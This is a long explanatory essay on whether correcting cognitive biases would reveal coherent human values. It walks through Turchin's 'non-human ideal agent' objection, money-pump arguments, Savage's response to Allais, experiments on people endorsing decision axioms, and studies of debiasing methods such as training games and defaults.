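# Debiasing human judgement to reach coherent values, and the objection that the idealised agent is not human

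## The proposal, the objection and the ideas they rest on

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce cognitive biases, the systematic errors that people make when they judge and choose. The methods include training, checklists and other aids to thought, and changes to how a form or a shop presents a choice. Some writers hope debiasing can do more than improve forecasts and prevent bad purchases. They hold that people have values of their own but fail to live by them because of their biases, and that correcting those biases would leave a person whose values fit together and who reliably acts on them. Critics reply that such a person would not be a human being, and that nobody can separate people's biases from their values.

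### Values, preferences and biases

Suppose a woman cares about spending the evening with her young daughter. This is a value, something she cares about for its own sake and would give as a reason for what she does. She would rather leave the office at six than at eight, which is a preference, a ranking of one option above another. Nearly every afternoon she underestimates how long her last task will take, so she gets home after her daughter's bedtime. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. It is a cognitive bias because her estimates are almost always too low, rather than scattered evenly around the truth.

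A preference ranking carries much less information than the reason behind it, though many writers use "value" and "preference" interchangeably. The woman might want to leave at six for her daughter's sake or because she hates the late train, and her ranking would be the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues, against rational choice theory, that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values.

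In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the even chances of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. So anyone who calls a judgement or choice biased has to be able to name the standard it departs from.

*What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), by the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two standards for human thinking. Epistemic rationality means making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality means "systematically achieving your values", whatever they are. Probability theory supplies the standard for belief. Yudkowsky gives an example from psychology experiments, in which people judge that a man called Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. They are mistaken, because if ten in a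 hundred men like Bill play jazz, at most ten can be accountants who play jazz. In symbols, P(A) ≥ P(A, B) for any A and B.

Decision theory supplies the standard for choice. In its usual form, expected utility theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and weights that number by the outcome's probability. She then adds up the results for each available action and takes the action with the highest total. The theory does not specify which outcomes deserve high numbers, so errors of choice are harder to establish than errors of belief. A clock is enough to show that the woman misjudges her afternoons, but showing that she is wrong to be in the office at eight requires knowing how much her daughter's bedtime and her work matter to her.

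Yudkowsky says that rational thought has to consider instincts and emotions, and he denies that rationality means acting like Mr. Spock, the unemotional officer of *Star Trek*. In his view, the values that a person tries to achieve include care for other people. He also concedes that nobody can carry out the full mathematics on most real problems. A person can use the two theories to see in which direction to improve, though no human being meets them exactly.

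### Where the proposal comes from

Most of the evidence that people depart from these standards in regular ways goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their work began in 1969 with a conversation about errors of judgement, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities with a small number of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which generally work well but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". They compared this with how people judge distance, which is partly by how sharp an object looks. This is sensible because distant objects look less sharp, but on a hazy day the same rule makes objects seem further away than they are.

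One of their experiments illustrates the method. They gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and asked how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so that strength cancels out when we compare them, and the first group's odds should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the second group's. The two groups gave practically the same answers. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained no clue to whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, and both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at one half.

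With no sketch, participants correctly answered 70 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. So they knew how to use the proportions, but stopped using them once they had a description. The experiment is about belief and has no bearing on what the participants wanted, or on whether their wants fitted together. Even so, its result understandably encourages the idea that people are already competent reasoners and only need the interference removed.

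Yudkowsky brought this research to a much wider readership. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach Bayes' theorem to his mailing list, and later turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed AI safety research required. From November 2006 he and Robin Hanson were the main writers of the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and in early 2009 his posts there became the initial material for the community site LessWrong. The rationalist community grew up around that site. EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes it as a social and intellectual movement interested in cognitive bias, Bayesian ideas about knowledge and risks to human survival. Some of its members later developed and taught techniques offline at the Center for Applied Rationality.

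In *What's a Bias?*, Yudkowsky defines cognitive biases as obstacles to truth that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery", rather than from a lack of information or computing power. He excludes false beliefs that a person has picked up, the effects of brain damage and cultural customs. This definition is narrower than Kelly's account, and narrower than the proposal needs, because it covers only belief, and a person with no false beliefs can still choose badly.

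Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong contributor, covers choice as well in *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* (2011). He writes that habit and bias lead people to make many decisions that do not serve their goals, and he calls the remedy the project of debiasing ourselves. One of his examples is Concorde, which the British and French governments continued because they had already spent so much, even though they knew long before the first aircraft was complete that it would lose money. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. Muehlhauser proposes to measure these failures with tests from economics, such as whether a person's choices obey the axioms of rational choice.

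Yet he sees human beings as a collection of "messy little modules", including the ones that produce anger and bias, and rejects the idea that they are rational beings held back by anger, fear and bias. He says the few modules that handle logic and the pursuit of goals are slow and seldom used. Someone can therefore think that debiasing helps people reach their goals without believing that they have a coherent set of values underneath.

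### Turchin's version

The boldest form of the proposal appears in an essay by one of its critics, Alexey Turchin, who writes on the risks of advanced AI. The essay asks whether human values exist at all. As he describes the rationalist view, a human being has a constant set of values but acts on them irrationally because of numerous cognitive biases. Training and debiasing could then presumably produce a "rational person" who acts consistently and achieves those values effectively. Turchin objects that a wholly rational person with coherent, altruistic values is "completely non-human". He says that human values cannot easily be separated from biases, and adds that mild forms of mental disorder may be part of ordinary human nature, so nobody knows whether a truly healthy human mind exists.

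The word "altruistic" goes beyond the proposal as Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser put it. Coherence concerns how a person's preferences relate to one another. The usual example is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A miser or a man who lives for revenge can meet that condition. Yudkowsky allows that many people's values include the good of others, but debiasing would not make someone care about others if they didn't already. Turchin's ideal agent is therefore strange in both its consistency and its selflessness, and a reader who finds it inhuman may be reacting to either.

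### The argument in six steps

Without the altruism, the proposal comes to this:

1. People have fairly stable values.
2. Cognitive biases make people's choices depart from those values.
3. The person, or an outside observer, can tell the biases apart from the values.
4. Debiasing can remove the biases and leave the values as they were.
5. What remains is coherent.
6. The person has reason to accept the result as his or her own values.

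None of these writers numbers the steps, but the full conclusion needs all of them, as the example of the woman at the office shows. If her wish to be with her daughter came and went with her mood, debiasing would have no stable value to work towards. If she stayed late because she did not much care, her bad estimates would not be what kept her from home. Someone has to be able to tell which of these is the case. Correcting her estimates also has to leave her values unchanged. A log of how long her tasks really take should make her estimates more accurate without making her care less about the work or more about bedtime.

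Unlike the earlier steps, the last two concern form and authority. Step 5 claims that the woman's corrected preferences will not contradict one another. Step 6 concerns the authority of those preferences over her. If a better-informed and clearer-headed version of her would give up her job, the actual woman may still ask why that should decide what she does. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a plan for a powerful AI to act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", as *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes it. The plan depends on a good answer to a similar question.

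### Two objections

Turchin makes his two complaints together, and they are easy to run into one. They attack different steps.

The complaint that nobody can separate biases from values targets step 3. Suppose two of the woman's colleagues look at her record of late evenings. One sees the planning fallacy, while the other thinks she enjoys the work more than she admits and makes a hopeful estimate at four o'clock to give herself permission to stay. If the second colleague is right, the low estimates serve something she values, and "correcting" them would work against her. If there is no way to decide between the two readings, that also undermines step 2, because nobody can say that her choices depart from her values, and step 4, because nobody could check that the treatment left those values unchanged.

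The LessWrong contributor PhilGoetz made this point before Turchin did. In *Human errors, human values* he considers the wish to punish criminals. Most of his readers had agreed that this wish is an error wherever a painless and cheaper method would prevent crime equally well, because the wish presumably evolved to reduce crime. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, and there are more efficient ways to reproduce, so PhilGoetz asks whether that desire is also an error to be erased. He wants a general procedure for telling values from errors, and sees no point in trying to build human values into machines until someone has one.

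Critics make this objection in stronger and weaker forms. Turchin claims only, in a heading, that the separation is not easy. PhilGoetz, in the essay that opens with *Ethics is not geometry*, denies that there is any principled line in a brain between what an organism wants and the procedures by which it acts. An intermediate position is that a line may exist but behaviour will not reveal it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have given a mathematical proof for this position.

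Even if someone found the procedure and could list the woman's biases separately from her values, the objection that the result is not human would still apply. Turchin can object to step 6 on the grounds that a being who acted only on those values would be so unlike her, or anyone, that she has no reason to regard its values as hers. PhilGoetz makes a version of this objection to step 4. He argues that if you extract a set of propositions from an existing agent and build a new agent that applies them with an "improved" logic in a different environment, you cannot claim that the new agent has the same values. For him, a value consists of a person's knowledge, reasoning and environment taken together, so repairing the reasoning changes the value.

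Step 5 can fail even if both objections are wrong. With correct estimates, the woman would know exactly what she gives up with each evening in the office, but that would not settle how to weigh a daughter against work that she loves. Even knowing every fact, she might rank the two differently on Monday and Thursday. PhilGoetz remarks that preferences come from an evolutionary process that does not guarantee consistency. If he is right, some of the incoherence in what people want may belong to the values themselves and would remain after every bias was removed.

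## What coherence requires and whether people accept it on reflection

According to step 5, the preferences of the woman at the office would no longer contradict one another once someone had corrected her biases. Decision theorists define such contradictions precisely, as violations of a set of axioms that coherent preferences must satisfy. Step 5 holds only if these axioms are worth obeying and people who have corrected their errors would obey them.

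### The axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two options X and Y, a person finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. She can be indifferent, finding each at least as good as the other, but she cannot have a gap, where she has no ranking at all. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the woman cannot decide between her present job and one with shorter hours in another town. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred dollars a year in either job would make her prefer that job. If she is just as undecided with the bonus, she has a gap.

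The second axiom is transitivity, which rules out preferences that go round in a circle.

Independence is about preferences between gambles. Suppose the woman would rather take her daughter to the zoo than to the beach, and a coin toss will decide whether they go on that outing or visit an aunt. Independence requires her to prefer "zoo on heads, aunt on tails" to "beach on heads, aunt on tails". Both gambles include the same chance of visiting the aunt, so the visit should make no difference to which she prefers. In symbols, if p is better than q, then λp + (1 − λ)r is better than λq + (1 − λ)r, for any gamble r and any probability λ above zero.

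Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet these three axioms and a more technical one called continuity, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This is possible only if her preferences meet all four axioms. The theorem gives "coherent" an exact meaning, but it does not show why anyone should be coherent.

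### The money pump

The best-known argument for coherence is that incoherent people can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any option for one he prefers. If he starts with A, he will pay a trader a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. He then has what he started with and is three dollars poorer, although he counted every trade as an improvement.

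One reply is that if he knows about all three offers, he can avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last. Once he holds B, he will pay for A. So if he accepts B, he ends up with A after paying three dollars, and if he refuses it, he keeps C after paying one. He prefers C to A, so he refuses B and makes only the first trade, which he wanted.

But the trader can arrange the offers differently and announce them all in advance. The man can first pay a dollar to keep A and end the dealing. If he declines, he can swap A for B for free, which also ends it. If he declines that too, he can swap A for C or keep A. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B, and he pays the dollar. He could have kept A for free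 by declining all three offers, but he paid because he looked ahead.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds the argument to this stricter standard, where the man knows in advance what offers he will face. His one way out is to resolve at the start to refuse three times and then stick to it. But at the last offer he would have to keep A and turn down C, which he prefers, so he can keep his cyclic preferences only by not acting on one of them.

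Few people ever meet a trader who exploits cyclic preferences. The money-pump argument is still a good one against such preferences, because it describes a case where someone following their own preferences would pay for something they could have had for free.

### Gaps in a person's preferences

It is much less clear that a person with gaps in her preferences must lose anything. Suppose the woman cannot rank her present job against the one with shorter hours, and still could not if her present job paid a thousand dollars less. She might move to the job with shorter hours and later return to her old job at the lower pay, since she has nothing against either move. She would then be worse off than when she started, doing the same job for a thousand dollars less.

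Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that she can easily avoid this. She need only follow the rule of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She has turned down her old job at full pay, so she will not take it at lower pay. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between the shorter hours and the worse-paid job. Thornley was answering writers on AI safety who had cited theorems to show that any agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that some other available strategy beats. In his view no theorem states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about which preferences we can represent with utilities, and it does not mention losses.

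Some readers on LessWrong disagreed. One said that a trader could push an agent with gaps in whichever direction completed a cycle, since the agent would have no reason to object. That works against someone without Thornley's rule, but someone who follows the rule does have a reason to object. Another reader asked how following the rule differs from coming to prefer the shorter hours to the worse-paid job. The woman would behave the same way from then on in either case.

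This second reply is stronger, but it does not help step 5 much. Suppose the woman had started in the job with shorter hours and someone had offered her the worse-paid job. She has turned nothing down yet, so Thornley's rule allows her to accept. Which job she ends up acting as if she prefers depends on the order of the offers. If her preferences become complete this way, that order has filled the gap rather than revealed a ranking she already had. Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump against gaps, as well as against cycles and breaches of independence. So philosophers disagree about whether even ideal agents must have complete preferences.

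### Savage changes his mind

Independence has a famous counterexample, which first arose in the choices of one of the theory's founders. In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his axioms of rational choice at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's choices violated independence. He described the episode two years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*.

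In the first situation, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second situation, Gamble 3 offers an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Both otherwise pay nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 offers a fortune for certain, so the 1 per cent chance of winning nothing in Gamble 2 seems a real threat. Gambles 3 and 4 will both probably pay nothing. Gamble 4's 10 per cent chance of winning feels much like Gamble 3's 11 per cent, and its prize is five times as large.

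No set of utilities fits both answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of s and $2,500,000 a utility of b. Preferring Gamble 1 means that s > 0.10b + 0.89s, which simplifies to 0.11s > 0.10b. Preferring Gamble 4 means the opposite, that 0.10b > 0.11s.

Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
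| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so they give him no reason to prefer either. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He therefore faces the same choice in both situations, between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage decided he would rather have the $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

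Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error" but that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. Many people never feel that attraction. *The Noble Savage* (2010), a blog post by a teacher who has put the question to classes for many years, reports that only about a third of the students answer as Savage first did.

Some people defend the original answers by describing the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 will know they gave up a guaranteed fortune. That may be worse than winning nothing on Gamble 4, where nothing was the likely result. If the two count as different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears, and Savage had no error to correct. But we could defend almost any pattern of choice this way, by finding some feeling that makes two similar outcomes different, and independence would then rule out almost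 nothing. To apply the axiom, someone has to decide which feelings count as part of the outcome, and the axiom doesn't specify this.

### Something must change, but what?

Savage's table shows that choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is inconsistent, but not that Gamble 4 was the wrong choice. Someone with more taste for risk could study the same table, prefer ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 to a certain $500,000, and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead. That person would be just as consistent as Savage, who decided by asking what he personally would prefer.

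There are more ways to resolve a cycle. The man who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first gives the ranking B, C, A, reversing the second gives C, A, B, and reversing the third gives A, B, C. Each option comes top in one of these rankings, so transitivity does not determine even which option he likes best.

In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue that an outsider who wants to correct someone's choices has to find a fault in how the person formed a particular preference, because a breach of an axiom does not show which preference is mistaken. They think that Savage's own reasoning was sound and that he did reason his way to satisfying his axiom. But they deny that his example supports economists who claim to find and counteract other people's errors, because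 those economists mean something different by an error than Savage did.

### Arguing people into the axioms

Savage was unusually committed to his theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about other people. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several of the axioms with participants in free-form conversations. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) says this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. The paper also lists the work's weaknesses, including small samples, weak or absent incentives, and experimenters who sometimes guided participants as they reconsidered.

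In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then showed each person a written argument for the answers they had not given. When the participants chose again, the most common pattern of answers still broke the independence axiom. The sample was small, and no money was at stake.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated this test with 147 participants and paid them according to one of their choices. At first, 60 participants broke Savage's principle. After reading his argument, 32 of them switched to answers that obeyed it. The other 87, who had obeyed the principle, read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to answers that broke it. The number of violations therefore went from 60 to 61. Of these 61 people, 50 gave the same pair of answers that Savage first gave in Paris, and 11 broke the principle in the opposite way.

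If the researchers had presented only Savage's argument, and the other 87 had stood by their answers, violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, which would have looked like a success for the axiom. Presenting the arguments for both sides is a fairer test, and its results favour neither side. The 28 who still disagreed after reading Savage's argument are also hard to dismiss as careless, since it addressed the specific choices in front of them.

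### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed rules for making choices to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, without arguing for or against them. Each rule appeared as a diagram with coloured circles, and participants said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity and independence. The other six were the same axioms reversed, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the axioms on them. Whenever participants broke a rule they had selected, the computer displayed the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions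 might determine the participant's earnings.

About 85 per cent selected any given axiom and about 10 per cent selected any given upside-down rule, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them. But wanting to follow an axiom did not help people to follow it. Those who had selected an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, which is not a significant difference.

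Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, testing only independence. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way in both experiments.

| Rule that people selected and broke | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices, still in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
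| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| All upside-down rules, laboratory | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Upside-down independence, online | 216 | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

Across all the axioms, people changed their choices far more often than they gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the conflicts people left unresolved. In the main experiment, the share left unresolved rose from 31 per cent at the first opportunity to resolve a conflict to 40 per cent at the last, but this rise could have been chance.

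The results for independence are much weaker. In the laboratory, people left almost half of these conflicts unresolved. Online, people treated independence and its reverse almost identically. Some people who "corrected" their choices may have been willing to follow any rule they had already selected.

The online participants also answered ten puzzles that measure whether people stop to think before giving an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their gambles to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation. Still, if clear thinking led people to accept independence, we would expect the more reflective participants to change their gambles to fit it more often, but they did so less often.

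### Which axioms hold up

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, and allowed for the fact that some people contributed many more conflicts than others. They found that people corrected their choices reliably more often for an axiom than for its upside-down version in only two cases. One was transitivity. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which forbids someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick B when only A and B are on offer. (Despite the name, it is a different condition from independence.)

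They then tested this second axiom on 451 Americans online in March 2025. Of these, 78 per cent selected the axiom and 51 per cent selected its opposite, which means many selected both. People who had selected and broken the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is real, but people left most violations uncorrected even for an axiom they seem to accept.

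Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why independence fared poorly. People may reject it, or they may find mixtures of gambles too complicated to see that they have broken it. The difference matters for step 5, because better reasoning would lead people to obey independence if the difficulty is complexity, but might leave the violation in place if they reject the principle. The Osnabrück result favours rejection, since the argument there spelled out how the principle applied to each participant's own choices. Bayle and colleagues also raise a doubt about the evidence on transitivity. In two of the three sets of gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck used to test it, one option was probably so much better than the others that only an inattentive person would produce a cycle, and people readily correct mistakes of that sort.

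Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, chose gambles where a person might have a reason to break the axiom. In one set, a random draw decides among three states with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

| | State 1 (40%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Option Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Option Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

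Someone who hates to find that the other option would have paid much more may choose Y over X, for fear of getting €5 in state 2 when she could have had €14. She may choose Z over Y, for fear of getting €3 in state 3 instead of €9, and X over Z, for fear of getting €9 in state 1 instead of €24. Her preferences form a cycle, and she can give a reason for each of them. In a 1991 experiment that used half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made these same three choices.

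Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn on four axioms. They left out the upside-down versions of the axioms, which they thought might make the real ones look better by contrast, and they let everyone revise, including people who had never selected the axiom. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

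The figure was 73 per cent for transitivity and 91 per cent for branch independence, the rule behind Savage's ticket table. Under this rule, a payoff that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Only 40 per cent of participants had endorsed it to begin with. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found a more favourable result for branch independence, with 55 per cent of conflicts corrected, but this was based on only 22 conflicts.

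Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from whom they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, which excluded anyone who rejected the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Their headline figure, that 52 per cent of people intentionally violate at least one axiom, covers only the people they could classify, who were fewer than half of the 237 participants. Among all participants, the figure is about 23 per cent. Roughly 11 per cent never broke an axiom, another 11 per cent made only mistakes, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

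### Reconsidering changes the preferences too

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They then pointed out where the answers conflicted with expected utility theory and let the students reconsider. With one exception, the new answers were on average more consistent with the axioms. This is the strongest support for step 5 in any of these experiments, though the students had no money at stake.

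An earlier summary of the study, for a seminar at the University of Michigan, added that the reconsidered choices may also show less aversion to risk. The axioms do not require this, since both cautious and bold investors can obey all of them. If the finding is right, the students not only made their answers more consistent but also, on average, moved towards bolder investments. Benjamin and colleagues assume that the second answers are closer to what the students really prefer. Someone else might think that the process of reconsidering nudged the students towards risk. Checking the answers for consistency cannot show which explanation is right.

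### What is left of step 5

Most people do want their preferences to be transitive, and many will repair a cycle that came from carelessness. To that extent, debiasing should make people more coherent. But the evidence does not support the full claim of step 5. Some people still violate independence after reading the best argument for it, and some stand by cycles they had a chance to correct. There is hardly any evidence either way on completeness, because these experiments made people pick one gamble or another and so could not reveal whether there were options they were unable to rank.

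The weaker claim, that people can usually make their preferences coherent if they want to, still holds. The woman at the office could decide that bedtime comes first every weekday and keep to it, which would give her a single ranking instead of one for Monday and another for Thursday. But she would get that ranking by making a decision about her life, and she would be just as coherent if she decided to put work first.

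## How debiasing is done and how well it works

Even if the woman at the office decides that bedtime comes first, she will miss it if she thinks at four o'clock that an hour's work will take twenty minutes. She could learn to make better estimates, or she could ask a colleague to take over whatever she has not finished by half past five. Learning would change the woman herself, and she would keep the skill in her next job, whereas the arrangement with the colleague would change only her situation and leave her estimates as bad as before.

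Step 4 is the claim that debiasing can remove the biases and leave the values as they were. Researchers can judge whether a method works in three ways. They can measure accuracy of judgement, which for the woman means how closely her estimates match the clock. They can measure the quality of decisions, usually with a problem that has a known best answer. Or they can measure success by a person's own aims, such as how often the woman gets home on the evenings when she wants to be there. Most trials use one of the first two measures, but the third is needed to test the proposal's claim that people will achieve their values.

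### Methods that change the person

One method is to warn people about a bias. A teacher might warn a class, for example, that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, which is called the planning fallacy. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier research and judged warnings to be the cheapest method but also the least effective. Warnings can fail because a person may know all about the planning fallacy and still feel sure that today's report will be quick.

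Considering the opposite is a common remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a person who estimates that she will finish a task by half past five then supposes that she has turned out to be wrong and lists the likely reasons, such as figures that did not add up or a call from a client. She then makes a new estimate.

Training in statistics teaches rules that can replace intuition. The most useful rule for the woman is to start from a comparison class. Before considering the details of today's task, she asks how long the last twenty similar tasks took. If the average was ninety minutes, she starts from ninety and lowers her estimate only if today's task differs in a way that should make it quicker.

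*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that statistics courses, and graduate training in psychology and medicine, lead people to apply statistical rules to everyday problems. But students choose their courses and aren't randomly assigned to them, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the teaching. Expertise also tends not to transfer beyond the area where people learned it. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like their patients, change their minds about a treatment when they are told its death rate instead of its survival rate.

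In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed combining several methods: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it skews their judgement, show them their own errors, and coach them through practice. Morewedge and colleagues used all of these in a computer game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The player looks for a missing neighbour and makes judgements on limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases and the player learns how biased those judgements were. The player then practises on new problems, with immediate feedback.

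### Methods that change the situation

Paying people for correct judgements only helps if they know what they are doing wrong. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, researchers paid participants to judge correctly whether a treatment worked, and found no conclusive improvement. They suspect that participants already believed their method was good. Incentives can also change what an action means to people. Morewedge and colleagues describe Israeli daycare centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy.

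Decision aids, such as checklists and charts, reduce how much people have to work out for themselves. Sometimes changing the unit is enough. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons (6.25 − 5), while going from 34 to 50 saves only about 0.94 (2.94 − 2), although the second improvement looks far bigger. Buyers compare cars more accurately when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. This is a very clear case of debiasing, because it helps buyers who want to save fuel do so without changing what they want.

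Defaults, by contrast, work by using a bias, so their success is not evidence that anyone can remove one. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues cite, university employees were 36 per cent more likely to get a flu vaccination if an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than if it gave them a link for booking one. The employees were as inclined as ever to go along with whatever someone had already arranged. The university used that inclination, and could have used it to fill a less useful appointment. A good default may leave people better off, and there is some evidence that people prefer the results, but somebody else has to decide which option is the good one.

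### Accuracy of judgement

Morewedge and colleagues tested their game against a half-hour training video. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases and were then randomly assigned to play the game or watch the video. They took a second version of the test immediately afterwards, and 196 of them took a third online two months later. The second experiment tested 238 people on three other biases, using a new game and video, with the last test after three months.

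The table shows how far the average bias fell, measured against the spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 2–3 months later | Video, at once | Video, 2–3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (seeing bias in others but not in oneself) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character when circumstances explain it) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
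| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring (relying too much on the first number one considers) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for an hour or less of training, and they extended beyond the kinds of problem in the game. The first game taught three forms of confirmation bias, and two months later players had also improved on three forms it left out.

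The main weakness is that everyone received some training, so we cannot tell how much people improved just from having taken a similar test before. But practice does not explain why the game did better than the video, since both groups took the same tests. Several of the researchers had also helped make the games, although outside analysts checked the results.

Straight after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart, yet overall the players committed the biases less. Knowing what a bias is and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills, which helps to explain why warnings have disappointing results.

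The bias blind spot can stop people from trying to debias themselves at all. If the woman thinks only her colleagues suffer from the planning fallacy, she will not bother to keep a log of her own tasks. Researchers measure the blind spot by how much less biased people think they are than their peers. Any one person may be right about this, but people cannot on average be less biased than average. The game noticeably reduced players' blind spot, and the effect had hardly faded after two months. But the woman could accept that she is as bad at estimating as everyone else without getting any better at it.

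Forecasting is a harder test of debiasing than a questionnaire, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The Good Judgment Project was a university team in a series of forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned its volunteers to either no training or less than an hour of training on comparison classes, updating a forecast on new evidence, and common biases. The volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

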